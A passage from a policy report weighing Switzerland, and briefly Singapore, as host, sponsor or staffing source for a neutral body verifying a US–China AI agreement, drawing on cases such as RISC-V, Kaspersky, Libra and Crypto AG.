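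Finally, Algeria's certificate gave both governments what they wanted, so neither had a reason to punish Algeria for issuing it. An attestor's hardest task would be telling Washington that an American company had cheated, or telling Beijing the same about a Chinese one. None of the Swiss mandates requires Switzerland to make such a finding.

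## Technology organisations that relied on Swiss neutrality

Private organisations can move to a neutral country without asking rival governments for consent. In the past decade a chip standards body, a Russian antivirus company and a digital currency project put part of their operations in Switzerland, at least partly so that foreign governments would trust them more or leave them alone. Long before that, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments that trusted it because it was Swiss, while American and West German intelligence secretly owned it. None of these organisations served as an attestor, but their histories are evidence of how much being based in Switzerland helps when a great power objects, and of how Swiss officials behave when secrets held in Switzerland are useful to them.

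### RISC-V moves out of Delaware

RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out. Anyone may build a RISC-V chip, whereas the British company Arm charges for its competing instruction set. The RISC-V Foundation, a non-profit based in Delaware, maintained the RISC-V standard. According to the South China Morning Post's *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*, the Pentagon had supported the technology's development, and the foundation's more than 325 members included Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei.

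Foreign members of the RISC-V Foundation feared that American trade restrictions would cut them off. The foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, said that members around the world would be "a lot more comfortable" if it were not incorporated in the United States, and its board unanimously approved a move, according to Fierce Sensors' *RISC-V moves to neutral Switzerland over trade disruption*. In 2020 it became RISC-V International, a Swiss association. Tom's Hardware's *RISC-V Plans to Move From the US to Switzerland* reported that the foundation denied acting because of any one country, company or government. The timing partly supports the denial, because the foundation announced its intention to move in December 2018, five months before Washington put Huawei on its export blacklist. But Washington had already temporarily cut off ZTE, another Chinese company, by then.

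The move only partly separated RISC-V International from the United States. It still gets operational, technical and strategic support from the American Linux Foundation, and its American members remain subject to American law. This report distinguishes an attestor's location from its people, and many of RISC-V International's people did not move.

In 2023 Mike Gallagher, the chairman of the US House Select Committee on China, said that the Commerce Department should require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese companies on RISC-V, according to Evertiq, an electronics news site. That November he and other members of Congress from both parties wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, claiming that China was using RISC-V to undermine American export controls and calling for urgent action (House Select Committee on China, 2023).

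The department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and assessing whether its existing powers could address them, but it announced no restrictions. It also said it would need to be careful to avoid harming American companies in the international groups working on RISC-V, according to the South China Morning Post's *US is reviewing risks of China’s use of open-source RISC-V chip technology*.

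The department's own explanation for that caution is that a restriction would hurt American companies. Another is that American export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can freely read, and the RISC-V standard is public. Both reasons would have applied even if the foundation had stayed in Delaware, and both explain the caution better than Swiss neutrality might.

The move may still have reassured members, which was its main aim. A Chinese company deciding whether to spend years designing RISC-V chips would have reason to care that no American court could dissolve the body in charge of the standard. An attestor incorporated in Geneva would have the same benefit. But it would have no equivalent of the second protection, because its work would be confidential and its engineers would handle the kind of technology that export rules cover. A licence requirement like the one Gallagher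 proposed could stop Americans from working there without applying to the Swiss entity itself.

### Kaspersky's Swiss servers

In September 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company. From 2018 the company moved the processing of many foreign customers' data to Zurich and opened a centre there where outsiders could review its source code. The United States still banned Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity products in June 2024.

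The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) sets out the reasons. The bureau (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that also licenses chip exports. Its legal argument began with Russia's jurisdiction over Kaspersky. Kaspersky develops much of its software in Russia, a Russian company holds its intellectual property, and its founder and majority owner lives there. Russian law obliges companies under Russian jurisdiction to help the country's security service, the FSB, on request. Kaspersky disputed neither the jurisdiction nor the obligation.

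BIS cited Kaspersky's Swiss servers against the company. The rules it was applying cover only transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. BIS treated Switzerland like any other foreign country and listed the storage of North American users' data there, along with the company's Russian, British and Swiss entities, as facts that met this test.

BIS then asked who could access American customers' computers. Antivirus software runs in the core of the operating system, where it can read almost anything, and it needs constant updates. BIS feared that Russia could use this access to steal data or plant malicious code, and that Kaspersky could withhold an update to leave selected customers exposed. An attestor could likewise fail in two ways, by leaking secrets or by suppressing a finding.

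Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing and proposed technical safeguards. BIS replied that employees in Russia would still have access to the systems. It dismissed the company's existing data policies because they were internal rules that Kaspersky's leaders could change at will, and it found that none of the proposed safeguards would be completely effective.

Hostility to Russia probably made the US decision to ban Kaspersky easier, but it is probably not the full explanation. The Justice Department referred the case in August 2021, six months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war did not prompt the case. The ban also exempted Kaspersky's training, threat reports and purely informational consulting, none of which require access to a customer's machine. A government that only wanted to punish a Russian company would have had little reason to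 exempt them.

The published determination rests on what Russia could make Kaspersky do, and cites no proven case of it doing so. An attestor would have to meet a similar standard, since neither rival would wait for proof of a leak. China was on the same American list of "foreign adversaries" as Russia, so a verification site in Zurich that ran software maintained in Shanghai could face the same objection. Beijing could object to American engineers on the same grounds. Because a host can't resolve these objections by moving servers, the attestor would need staff and suppliers whom neither government can compel, or a design that prevents those people from reaching the data.

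A more complete move by Kaspersky might have satisfied the US government. The company kept its owner, its headquarters and most of its development in Russia, so its case is a poor test of what happens when a company leaves its home jurisdiction altogether.

### A currency project that tried both addresses

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that a group of companies would run through an association in Geneva. The executive in charge told the US Senate that the association had chosen Switzerland for its international institutions, not to escape American oversight.

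Libra needed American payment companies more than it needed a Swiss licence. In October 2019 two US senators warned Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that if they took part, they could expect regulators to scrutinise all their payment business more closely. All three withdrew within days. The senators did not need to act in Geneva, because the association's members had far more to lose at home than to gain from the project.

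The association cut back its plans and applied for a licence from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. It renamed the project Diem in December 2020. In May 2021 it withdrew the Swiss application and moved its main operations to the United States, where a Californian bank was to issue a digital coin worth one dollar. The association sold its assets in January 2022, and its chief executive said that talks with US federal regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead.

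Moving Facebook's digital currency project out of Geneva did not save it, so the location was probably not the main obstacle. Regulators in several countries worried about money laundering, financial stability, and Facebook's involvement in a currency so soon after its privacy scandals. French and German ministers objected as well as Americans, so this was not one great power overriding a neutral host.

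The pressure on members is what matters most for an attestor. A sponsor state might fund a verification body in Geneva, but the body would also need a bank, an insurer, a cloud supplier and auditors, and many of the best candidates do most of their business in the United States or China. A headquarters agreement would not stop a supplier from deciding that the contract isn't worth the trouble.

### What Swiss authorities knew about Crypto AG

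Foreign powers secretly controlled Crypto AG, whereas in the earlier cases a foreign power put pressure on an organisation from outside. Part of the Swiss state found out about this control and made use of it.

Crypto AG began making cipher machines in Switzerland in the 1950s. In 1970, American intelligence and the West German foreign intelligence service secretly became its joint owners. The company exported some machines with strong encryption and others with weak encryption that its owners could break. The Germans ended their involvement at the end of 1993, and the Americans continued the operation.

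Journalists obtained an internal CIA history of the operation and published parts of it in February 2020. The Swiss parliament's Control Delegation (GPDel), which oversees the intelligence services, then questioned 32 current and former officials and searched the surviving files. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that knowledge of the operation differed between Swiss government offices.

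| Swiss authority | What it knew | When |
|---|---|---|
| Federal police | An insider's allegation, which they could not prove | From 1977 |
| Foreign intelligence service | Who owned the company, and that it exported weak machines | From autumn 1993 |
| Defence ministers | Nothing from their intelligence service until it told Viola Amherd | August 2019 |
| The GPDel itself | The police's inconclusive results, then the operation | 1994, then November 2019 |

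The insider, Crypto AG's former head of research and development, told the police in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The army's signals office did not obtain a suitable machine, which had belonged to a neighbouring state, until 1982. A year later, it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not quite match the user documentation. Its specialists had both the device and a detailed accusation to check, so their inconclusive result is reason for caution about expecting inspectors to certify the chips in a mutually verified data centre, even if methods have improved since.

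The police tried again in 1994, after Iran jailed one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, for nine months. They questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company, and traced its ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein. They closed the case in 1995 without identifying the real owners.

The foreign intelligence service knew that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, but it told the police that it had no indication of this. The GPDel concluded that the service had put its own intelligence gathering and its relations with the Americans ahead of law enforcement, which it had no authority to do. The service's chief also withheld the truth from the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger, in a briefing note of March 1994. The CIA history claims that a member of the company's board told Villiger who really owned it. Villiger assumed that he had spoken with the man about the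 company but did not remember hearing who owned it, and the GPDel could not establish what was said.

After 2001 the relationship became closer. With the Americans' agreement, the Swiss service got lasting access to the weak encryption methods and used them to read foreign communications. The GPDel counts this as cooperation between the two services and therefore holds the Swiss authorities jointly responsible for what Crypto AG did. Switzerland benefited from the cooperation. Philippe Bauer, a member of the delegation, said it had been valuable when Libya was holding Swiss hostages, Swissinfo reported.

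The secret lasted nearly 26 years within the government. In 2017 the intelligence service's director, Markus Seiler, refused to accept a written note on it. His successor informed Amherd in August 2019, when American and German journalists were already investigating. The press exposed the operation, as Crescenzi and colleagues would expect in a democracy, but decades late and largely through leaked foreign documents.

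### The government's defence

In its formal reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the Swiss Federal Council (the cabinet) accepted that the intelligence service should have told its political leaders about the operation. It blamed officials who had deliberately kept the operation from them, and rejected the charge that the cabinet had underestimated the affair once it knew. It also said the case had not harmed Switzerland's credibility, since other states had hardly reacted.

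That silence is weak evidence. A government that had bought machines with poor encryption would not want to advertise it, and one with a capable intelligence service had little standing to complain. Any loss of trust might show up only later, when a state chose a different supplier or declined a Swiss offer. Journalists who saw the CIA history also reported that the Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto AG's Western ties and so never bought its machines. If so, the Chinese government was not relying on the company's Swiss nationality, though many smaller states were, and the revelations would have confirmed its suspicions.

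Lawyers and political scientists disagree about whether Switzerland broke its neutrality. The Zurich international lawyer Oliver Diggelmann sees a clear violation, because a permanently neutral state had acted as a "sidekick" for American spying. The Federal Council saw no breach of the Hague Convention of 1907 and considered its rule on equal treatment inapplicable. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel thinks the question matters only if the authorities knew, according to Swissinfo. Whether they did depends largely on whether a few senior intelligence officers count as "the authorities", though this would hardly matter to a rival whose secrets those officers were reading.

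Current law matters more for an attestor than who was right about the past. The GPDel concluded that the Swiss intelligence service and a foreign one may still jointly use a company in Switzerland to collect information about other countries. If the Swiss service takes part, the foreign service's work does not count as illegal espionage. The GPDel added that the law does not require Switzerland to treat all foreign states equally in intelligence matters, because the cabinet chooses the priority targets and partner services.

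Neither the GPDel's proposal nor the Federal Council's would forbid such operations. The GPDel wanted the Federal Council to be told of any that involved a Swiss company and to set criteria for which ones it would decide on itself. The Federal Council agreed only in part, preferring general criteria based on an operation's political importance, which it said it could write into a revision of the intelligence law.

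A treaty, such as an attestor's headquarters agreement with its host country, could ban the host's intelligence service from recruiting the attestor's staff, tampering with its equipment or helping anyone else to do so. But China would have to believe that the Swiss cabinet could enforce the ban on its own intelligence service, even though the cabinet's best defence in the Crypto AG affair was that it had not known what that service was doing.

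The affair also gives a reason for optimism, because buyers who could check a machine's design did better than those who relied on its maker's nationality. The GPDel found no sign that Crypto AG had ever supplied weak machines to the Swiss government, whose experts could examine and even influence the designs. Another Swiss manufacturer did sell the government insecure devices. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) includes findings by the Swiss broadcaster *SRF* that identify this manufacturer as Omnisec. The defence ministry learned of the problem and fixed it. Both rivals would inspect a mutually verified data centre before using it, so their position would be closer to the Swiss government's than to that of Crypto AG's foreign customers.

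### Proton and the host's own rules

Proton, a Geneva company known for encrypted email, built its business partly on Swiss privacy law. In July 2025 it chose Germany and Norway, rather than Switzerland, for the servers of its new AI assistant. It had lost faith in Switzerland because of proposed changes to surveillance law, according to Swissinfo's *Proton does not trust Switzerland to host its AI servers* (2025).

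The draft rules would have made more online services identify their users and, in some cases, keep records of their communications. They were still a draft at the end of 2025, so Proton was reacting to the risk that they would become law. The company was also campaigning against the rules, and its threat to invest abroad may have been partly a way to put pressure on the government. But moving servers is costly enough to suggest that its concern was real.

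Both countries Proton chose belong to NATO, so neutrality evidently mattered less to it than what the authorities could legally demand. An attestor would have different priorities, because it would have to satisfy Beijing as well as its own engineers. It could also ask for a treaty exemption from surveillance orders, which a private company can't get. But Proton's decision is a reminder that a host's ordinary laws can change during an AI agreement, for domestic reasons unrelated to either rival.

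### How far five cases can go

These organisations are a biased sample, because each became well known through a conflict or a scandal. The International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization have worked in Geneva for decades with both American and Chinese participants, and rarely attract news coverage. A fair estimate of how much it helps an organisation to be based in Switzerland would need to include such bodies and compare them with similar ones in Washington or Brussels.

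Even a random sample this small would be weak evidence. If a Swiss address protected organisations from a determined great power half the time, two failures out of two, like Kaspersky's and Diem's, would still happen one time in four. The cases also differ in almost everything besides their location (Kaspersky had a Russian owner, for example, and Diem was a planned currency), so it is hard to say how much Switzerland affected any outcome.

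A few cases can still disprove a general claim. Kaspersky's case shows that storing data in Switzerland does not shield a company whose staff answer to a rival government. In the Crypto AG case, Swiss officials secretly helped one side while other states trusted Swiss neutrality. That case cannot show how likely they would be to do so again with an organisation that both Washington and Beijing were watching.

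RISC-V is the hardest case to interpret because it is the only apparent success. The foundation moved to Switzerland to keep both its Chinese and American members, and it did keep them, but nobody knows how many would have left if it had stayed in Delaware. A better test would be an American order directly targeting RISC-V International, followed by a refusal to comply. The Commerce Department's reply of April 2024 fell well short of such an order.

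## Switzerland as a host: law, votes and official conduct

RISC-V International has only the protection that ordinary Swiss law gives any association. An attestor in Switzerland could get far more under the country's special law for international bodies. It is less certain how Swiss ministers would behave under pressure, but there is some evidence from 2026, when they had to apply neutrality to a war involving the United States, defend their neutrality policy in a referendum and bargain with Washington over tariffs.

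### The Host State Act and Geneva's organisations

The Host State Act, in force since 2008, lets the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, grant an international body tax exemptions, immunity from Swiss courts, and inviolability for its premises, archives and correspondence. The Federal Council can conclude the headquarters agreement itself, which saves time because citizens can force a referendum on most new laws. Parliament would still have to approve any large spending.

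The immunities an attestor could claim would depend on its legal form. An organisation that the United States and China created by treaty would qualify easily. The act also covers organisations made up mainly of states and public bodies and, in exceptional cases, other widely recognised international bodies. The vaccine alliance Gavi, a Swiss foundation whose board includes companies and charities, obtained immunities in 2009. A commercial auditing firm would almost certainly get none.

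About forty international organisations have their seats in Geneva. One of them, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), already holds confidential information from American and Chinese companies. It handles international patent applications, which normally stay confidential until 18 months after the first filing, and more of these come from China and the United States than from any other country. This is the closest thing Geneva has to a precedent for AI compliance verification, but patent applications are much less sensitive than a developer's training records, because applicants choose what to disclose and expect it to be published soon.

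The United States and China have fought over who runs WIPO. In 2020 a Chinese official, Wang Binying, was a leading candidate for director general. American officials campaigned against her, arguing that a Chinese head would put trade secrets at risk, and the members elected Daren Tang of Singapore instead. Switzerland's neutrality as host did nothing to settle the dispute, which was about the director's nationality.

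Immunities can't keep a great power in an organisation. The United States left the World Health Organization, which is based in Geneva, in January 2026. A great power could also withdraw from an attestor, however well the host country behaved.

### What ministers have offered

In July 2026 Geneva hosted the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the UN General Assembly had created the year before. Albert Rösti, the communications minister, told journalists afterwards that Switzerland favoured "minimal" international governance, with the UN setting the basic framework. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, he thought the industry would above all need a certification scheme for companies, based on best practice. He said that Switzerland, as a neutral intermediary, could offer "sound advice" while remaining aware that it had less standing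 than the United States and China.

Certification comes closest to an attestor's work. Rösti gave no details, but certifiers in other industries usually check a company's procedures against a published standard, at the company's request and expense. They don't look for what the company has hidden. Such a scheme could train people and produce testing standards that an attestor might later use, but Beijing could not learn from it whether an American developer had secretly exceeded a limit.

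Switzerland's next large opportunity is the AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the two priorities as using AI for prosperity and keeping it trustworthy and safe. The Federal Council has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of shaping the summit. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she has more experience than most diplomats of managing expensive shared machines for many governments.

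Swiss officials also took part in a consultation on what the summit should achieve. Two ambassadors, one from BAKOM and one from the foreign ministry, helped moderate a roundtable in April, and the organisers collected 52 substantive written replies. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) reports that contributors wanted a few practical products, such as audit templates and pilot projects, and advises against presenting the summit as a universal treaty process. The respondents chose to take part, so their views are no guide to Swiss opinion in general.

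Some of them argued that Switzerland's main asset is the "structural credibility" it has earned through institutions such as the financial regulator FINMA, more than neutrality alone. A regulator's willingness to act against domestic companies is better evidence than neutrality of whether Switzerland would publish an awkward finding. But FINMA is a debatable example because it supervised Credit Suisse in the years before the bank collapsed in 2023.

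Switzerland has made no known public offer to host verification of a US–China agreement, and neither Rösti's reported remarks nor the summit page contains one. Swiss diplomats may have raised the idea privately. There is also no agreement to verify yet, so the lack of a public offer does not mean Switzerland has refused.

### Sanctions on Russia and the September vote

Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, after a brief hesitation and under international pressure, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*. It has continued to follow the EU since. In February 2026 it adopted further parts of the 19th sanctions package, according to Global Trade Alert's *Switzerland* (2026).

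Opponents of this policy forced a referendum on an initiative to write "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution. It would have barred Switzerland from joining or cooperating with a military alliance unless the country was under attack or about to be, and from imposing sanctions on warring states without UN approval. More than 70% of voters and every canton rejected it on 27 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

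Fabio Wasserfallen, a political scientist at the University of Bern, told reporters that Swiss voters like neutrality and approve of how the government applies it, according to The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin*. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, also said the result was not a vote against neutrality. It can still be taken as a vote for less neutrality. Christoph Blocher, the former leader of the Swiss People's Party, who spent 2 million francs on the campaign, said that Switzerland had followed neutrality "less and less" and that Russia now saw it as a party to the conflict. Moscow agreed that the sanctions breached neutrality and had urged the Swiss to vote yes.

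Wasserfallen's reading fits the evidence better, since the ballot offered no option to weaken neutrality and all the major parties except Blocher's opposed the initiative. According to Swissinfo's analysis, doubts about the campaigners' motives also hurt the initiative. But Beijing and Washington would care less about what voters meant than about what the government is now free to do. Cassis said the government could keep deciding on sanctions case by case. Switzerland could therefore join measures against China without changing its constitution, and each power would have to guess how a future cabinet would use that freedom.

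A yes vote would have given China only limited reassurance. The proposed ban covered sanctions on countries at war. Because the United States and China are at peace, it would probably not have stopped Switzerland from copying peacetime restrictions on Chinese chip companies. In a war between them, the ban would have been very strict, because either country could veto the UN sanctions that it exempted.

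### Neutrality applied to Washington

The war in Iran was a better test of whether Switzerland would refuse a request from the United States. On 14 March 2026 the Federal Council classified the conflict as a war, which made the United States and Israel warring parties under the law of neutrality. Marjanović (2026), in *Federal Council has made up its mind*, notes that the Council took two weeks to decide and that the Social Democrats criticised the hesitation. Reuters reported that the government then refused two American requests for military flights over Switzerland and allowed three others.

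On 20 March Switzerland stopped new exports of war materiel. The Swiss Federal Council's *Iran conflict* (2026) explains that Swiss law did not permit new licences for a country engaged in an international armed conflict, and that the authorities had issued none for the United States since 28 February. Existing licences stayed valid because the government judged them irrelevant to the war. An expert group from three ministries would keep reviewing exports under these licences, along with goods with both civilian and military uses.

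These refusals did little harm to the United States, but their timing makes them more impressive. The Swiss Federal Council's *US additional tariffs* (2026) notes that Washington had opened two trade investigations against Switzerland on 11 and 12 March. Ministers therefore knew they were refusing a government that was about to decide on tariffs on Swiss goods. The refusals also had a precedent in 2003, when Switzerland banned military flights and arms exports during the Iraq war, according to Reuters.

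An attestor would benefit only partly from this firmness, because the government was following wartime rules. In peacetime, ministers would have to refuse on policy grounds, and such a refusal is harder to defend to Swiss exporters.

On 29 November, voters then approved, by 54% to 46%, a law that makes it easier to sell weapons to 36 named countries even if they are at war. The Irish Times' *A little less neutral* (2026) lists them as the 27 EU members and nine others, including the United States. China is not on the list. The government said it would not export arms to the United States for use in the Iran war. According to Ynet's *במשאל עם, אחרי כ-200 שנות ניטרליות*, the government could still resume licences for equipment that gives American forces no advantage there, such as parts for weapons that American companies build for European customers.

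The new law could cause trouble in a war between the United States and China, because Switzerland would then have to treat both sides equally in private arms exports. The government has kept the power to refuse sales for reasons of neutrality, and would have to use it against American buyers. Chinese officials can see which countries are on the list even if they do not expect a war.

### How Beijing treats Swiss neutrality

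China has been more guarded about Swiss neutrality than Russia has. Xinhua's report on the September vote quotes Cassis and several Swiss newspapers but no Chinese official.

Beijing gave its clearest public warning in 2022, while Switzerland was considering whether to adopt the EU's sanctions on Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang. China's ambassador in Bern told the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag* that relations would suffer if it did. Switzerland did not adopt the sanctions, though its government may have had reasons other than the warning. The contrast with Russia suggests that China judges Swiss neutrality mainly by whether Switzerland joins measures against China.

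Relations have since improved. On 30 October 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, and Xi Jinping attended the signing in Beijing of an updated free trade agreement. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, the agreement would let 99.8% of Swiss exports enter China duty-free within ten years, up from about half. The newspaper puts trade between the two countries at about 33.5 billion francs in 2025, excluding gold and other valuables. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that the deal also extends cooperation on digital trade and AI, and that both countries still have to ratify it.

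According to the Bulgarian site Pogled.info's account of the talks, Xi called Switzerland an important partner in Europe and described the relationship as one of equality, innovation and mutual benefit. Parmelin reaffirmed the one-China policy, under which Switzerland does not recognise Taiwan as a state. The account does not report either man mentioning neutrality. China evidently finds Switzerland useful, which would make it more willing to consider a Swiss proposal, but commercial goodwill is weak evidence that it would trust Swiss officials with its companies' secrets.

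### Location: a headquarters or a computing site

Switzerland is a strong candidate for the attestor's headquarters. The Host State Act provides the necessary immunities, and both powers have large diplomatic missions in Geneva. A registry and a meeting room need few imports that Washington could block.

Ordinary office technology would still be a weakness. In 2021 the federal administration chose four American cloud suppliers (Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle) and one Chinese one (Alibaba). A 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data from American providers even if the servers are abroad. The attestor would therefore have to run its own systems, at least for anything confidential, and make sure its headquarters agreement covered them.

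A mutually verified data centre would be much harder to protect from pressure because it needs advanced chips. American export rules can still apply to a chip after its sale, and giving Chinese officials joint control of a machine might require the US government's permission. Switzerland does have advanced chips. Alps, a public research supercomputer in Lugano, contains more than 10,000 Nvidia processors, and the 750-chip site described earlier would have about 7% as many. But an attestor could not just use part of Alps, because scientists share it and it was not designed to resist a hostile intelligence service. Respondents to the summit consultation also complained that Switzerland lacks production-grade computing certified for private or regulated work.

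The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, placed Switzerland in the middle of three groups of countries. The top group, eighteen close allies and partners, could import advanced chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes were shut out. Countries in the large middle group, including Switzerland and Singapore, faced national quotas. NATO membership did not decide the grouping, since the top group included Ireland, which is not a member, as well as Sweden and Germany, which are.

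The rule measured computing power by total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, this gives 989 × 16, or 15,824. Each middle-group country had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without counting against the quota.

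| | TPP | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Verification site described earlier | 11.9 million | 750 |
| Yearly allowance for one buyer | 26.9 million | About 1,700 |
| National quota to the end of 2027 | 790 million | About 50,000 |

The example site would have needed less than half of one buyer's yearly allowance, so the rule probably would not have hindered a modest verification site. American officials might still have objected to Chinese involvement on other grounds. The rule would have hindered large Swiss data centres, including any that held the rivals' computing power as a bond.

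The government never enforced the rule. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements took effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The episode is therefore limited evidence about policy today, but it does show that one administration judged Switzerland a less safe destination for chips than some EU countries, and that a later one could change the treatment of every country at once. A verification site would have to plan for several such reversals over its life. The most recent example is the chip rule of November 2026.

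War would add a legal problem. Marco Roscini, an international lawyer, says in Swissinfo's *Zwischen den USA und China* that the law of neutrality covers computers as well as territory. If the United States and China fought, Switzerland would have to stop both from using data centres on Swiss soil for operations against each other. Checking past training runs at a verification site would probably not count as such an operation, but one side might claim that the other was also using the site to study captured models. Swiss officials would then have to examine the site or close it, and either step could break the host's promise not to interfere.

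### Sponsor: tariffs and the trade texts

Switzerland could afford to be a sponsor. The Confederation and the canton of Geneva already run a foundation that gives international organisations cheap building loans, and the $23 million for the chips in the example is a small sum for a national government. However, Washington can put pressure on a sponsor through its trade.

The tariff dispute shows how. Blick's *Chronologie du bras de fer entre Donald Trump et la Suisse* traces it step by step.

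| Date | US tariff on Swiss goods |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | 39% takes effect |
| 14 November 2025 | The two governments announce a cut to 15% |
| 20 February 2026 | The US Supreme Court strikes down the emergency tariffs, and Trump imposes a temporary 10% |
| 24 July 2026 | 12.5%, compared with 10% for the EU |
| 25 November 2026 | Washington proposes new duties of up to 15% |

Trump justified the 39% tariff by citing a $40 billion trade deficit with Switzerland. American imports from Switzerland must be at least that large, so each percentage point of a tariff on all of them would come to at least $400 million a year, about 17 times the cost of the chips. Exemptions would reduce the figure, but a government that sponsored an attestor would risk far more in trade than it spent on the attestor.

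Switzerland chose to negotiate over the 39% tariff rather than retaliate, and its companies promised large investments in the United States. Its ministers had good economic reasons, and a small exporting country has few other options. The case still suggests that Switzerland is more likely to bargain than resist when Washington threatens its exports. It held firm over flights and weapons in March, but the stakes for its economy were lower then and its legal duty was clear.

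One line in the resulting trade texts matters for an attestor. In the *Joint Statement on a Framework for a United States* (2025), which SECO, the Swiss economics office, published on 14 November, the parties recognise that effective sanctions enforcement serves their shared interests and "intend to strengthen existing cooperation with regard to U.S. export controls and sanctions". The White House's *The United States, Switzerland, and Liechtenstein Reach a Historic Trade Deal* (2025) describes this as "expanding cooperation" that strengthens shared security.

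Switzerland has not bound itself to apply American export controls. By its own terms, the joint statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and "cooperation" could mean little more than helping to catch smugglers. It does refer to American controls, though, and most of those relevant to AI chips are aimed at China. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether Switzerland would tell the US government which chips and suppliers the attestor used.

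Switzerland's next step, the Swiss Federal Council's *Declaration by Switzerland* (2026), issued on 29 June, covers car standards, medical devices, testing bodies and government purchasing, but not export controls. It is not binding either, but talks on a binding treaty are under way, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *US tariffs* (2026). If the line on export controls reappears in the treaty, Beijing would have a much stronger objection to Swiss sponsorship.

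Two of the declaration's promises would also slightly favour the United States over China. Switzerland intends to treat American conformity assessment bodies, which test products against standards, no less favourably than its own. If Rösti's certification scheme relied on such bodies, American ones might be assured of equal treatment while Chinese ones were not. Switzerland also plans to deny equal treatment in central government purchasing to countries without binding procurement commitments. China has not joined the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, so a federal office that equipped a verification site might have to treat a bid from Nvidia more favourably than one from Huawei. An attestor that bought its own equipment under its own rules could avoid this requirement.

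The safest arrangement would be for Switzerland to share the sponsorship with countries that depend on other markets, and for all of them to pay several years in advance. Washington could still punish Switzerland for a finding it disliked, but doing so would not end the attestor's funding.

### Staff: the Zurich laboratories

Switzerland has many people who could do the technical work of verification. According to Swissinfo's *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword*, it had more than 110 AI researchers and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants in 2025, the highest rate in the world. That is roughly 10,000 people in a population of about nine million. Researchers at Swiss universities and public institutions built Apertus, an open language model, so some of them know how to train a model from start to finish.

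Many of the others work for companies that an attestor would inspect. Google has its largest engineering centre outside the United States in Zurich, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Apple and Meta have all expanded there. An inspector who used to work for one of them may own its shares or hope to return, which would give Beijing reason to object. Long bans on working for AI companies before and after the job would shrink the pool of candidates. The same companies bring Switzerland investment and skilled jobs, which gives the host an economic motive to inspect them leniently.

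Swiss inspectors would still be subject to American control. Swissinfo reports that in June 2026 the US government blocked all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced system, and the company had to withdraw it from the market without notice. Swiss staff examining an American model would also be foreign nationals, so a US–China agreement would have to exempt them explicitly. The US government could then stop an inspection by suspending the exemption.

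Swiss engineers would therefore be most useful in jobs that do not require access to American models, such as designing the tests, checking recorders and seals, or training inspectors from other countries. An attestor that relied on them to read both sides' code would need a long time to recruit them, and both governments would have to approve each person.

### Appointing authority: the strongest role

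A country needs no chips and very little money to name an arbitrator, and a Swiss president has named one in a dispute between the United States and a rival great power. After the American Civil War, the United States demanded compensation from Britain for damage done by the *Alabama* and other Confederate warships built in British yards. In 1871 the two governments agreed on a tribunal of five. Each government named one member, and the king of Italy, the emperor of Brazil and the president of the Swiss Confederation named one each. The tribunal met in Geneva and in 1872 ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million. Britain paid, although the British member had refused to sign the award.

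The arrangement has two features worth copying. The three outside members came from three countries, so no single neutral government controlled the result. The appointments also came before the tribunal heard the evidence, so there was little point in punishing Switzerland for its choice once the award was known.

Today a senior judge would be a better choice than the president to appoint the neutral chairman. The Swiss presidency rotates each year among the seven members of the Federal Council, and the president keeps running a ministry while in office. Parmelin, the president in 2026, was also the economics minister, so he would have been choosing the chairman while his ministry dealt with American tariffs and a trade agreement with China.

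## Singapore as a host: convening power and US chip controls

Singapore's leaders describe their policy towards Washington and Beijing as a refusal to choose sides, but the country has never claimed neutral status and so has none to lose. Shortly before he became prime minister in May 2024, Lawrence Wong told an interviewer that Singapore was neither pro-China nor pro-America but pro-Singapore.

Singapore's foreign policy leaves room to oppose a great power. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament that Singapore would impose its own sanctions, which it rarely does without a decision by the UN Security Council. He argued that a small state depends on the rule against invading one's neighbours and has to defend it even when a big country objects. The government banned exports to Russia of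 military goods and many kinds of electronics and computers, and blocked dealings with four Russian banks. Within days Russia put Singapore on its list of unfriendly countries, along with Switzerland.

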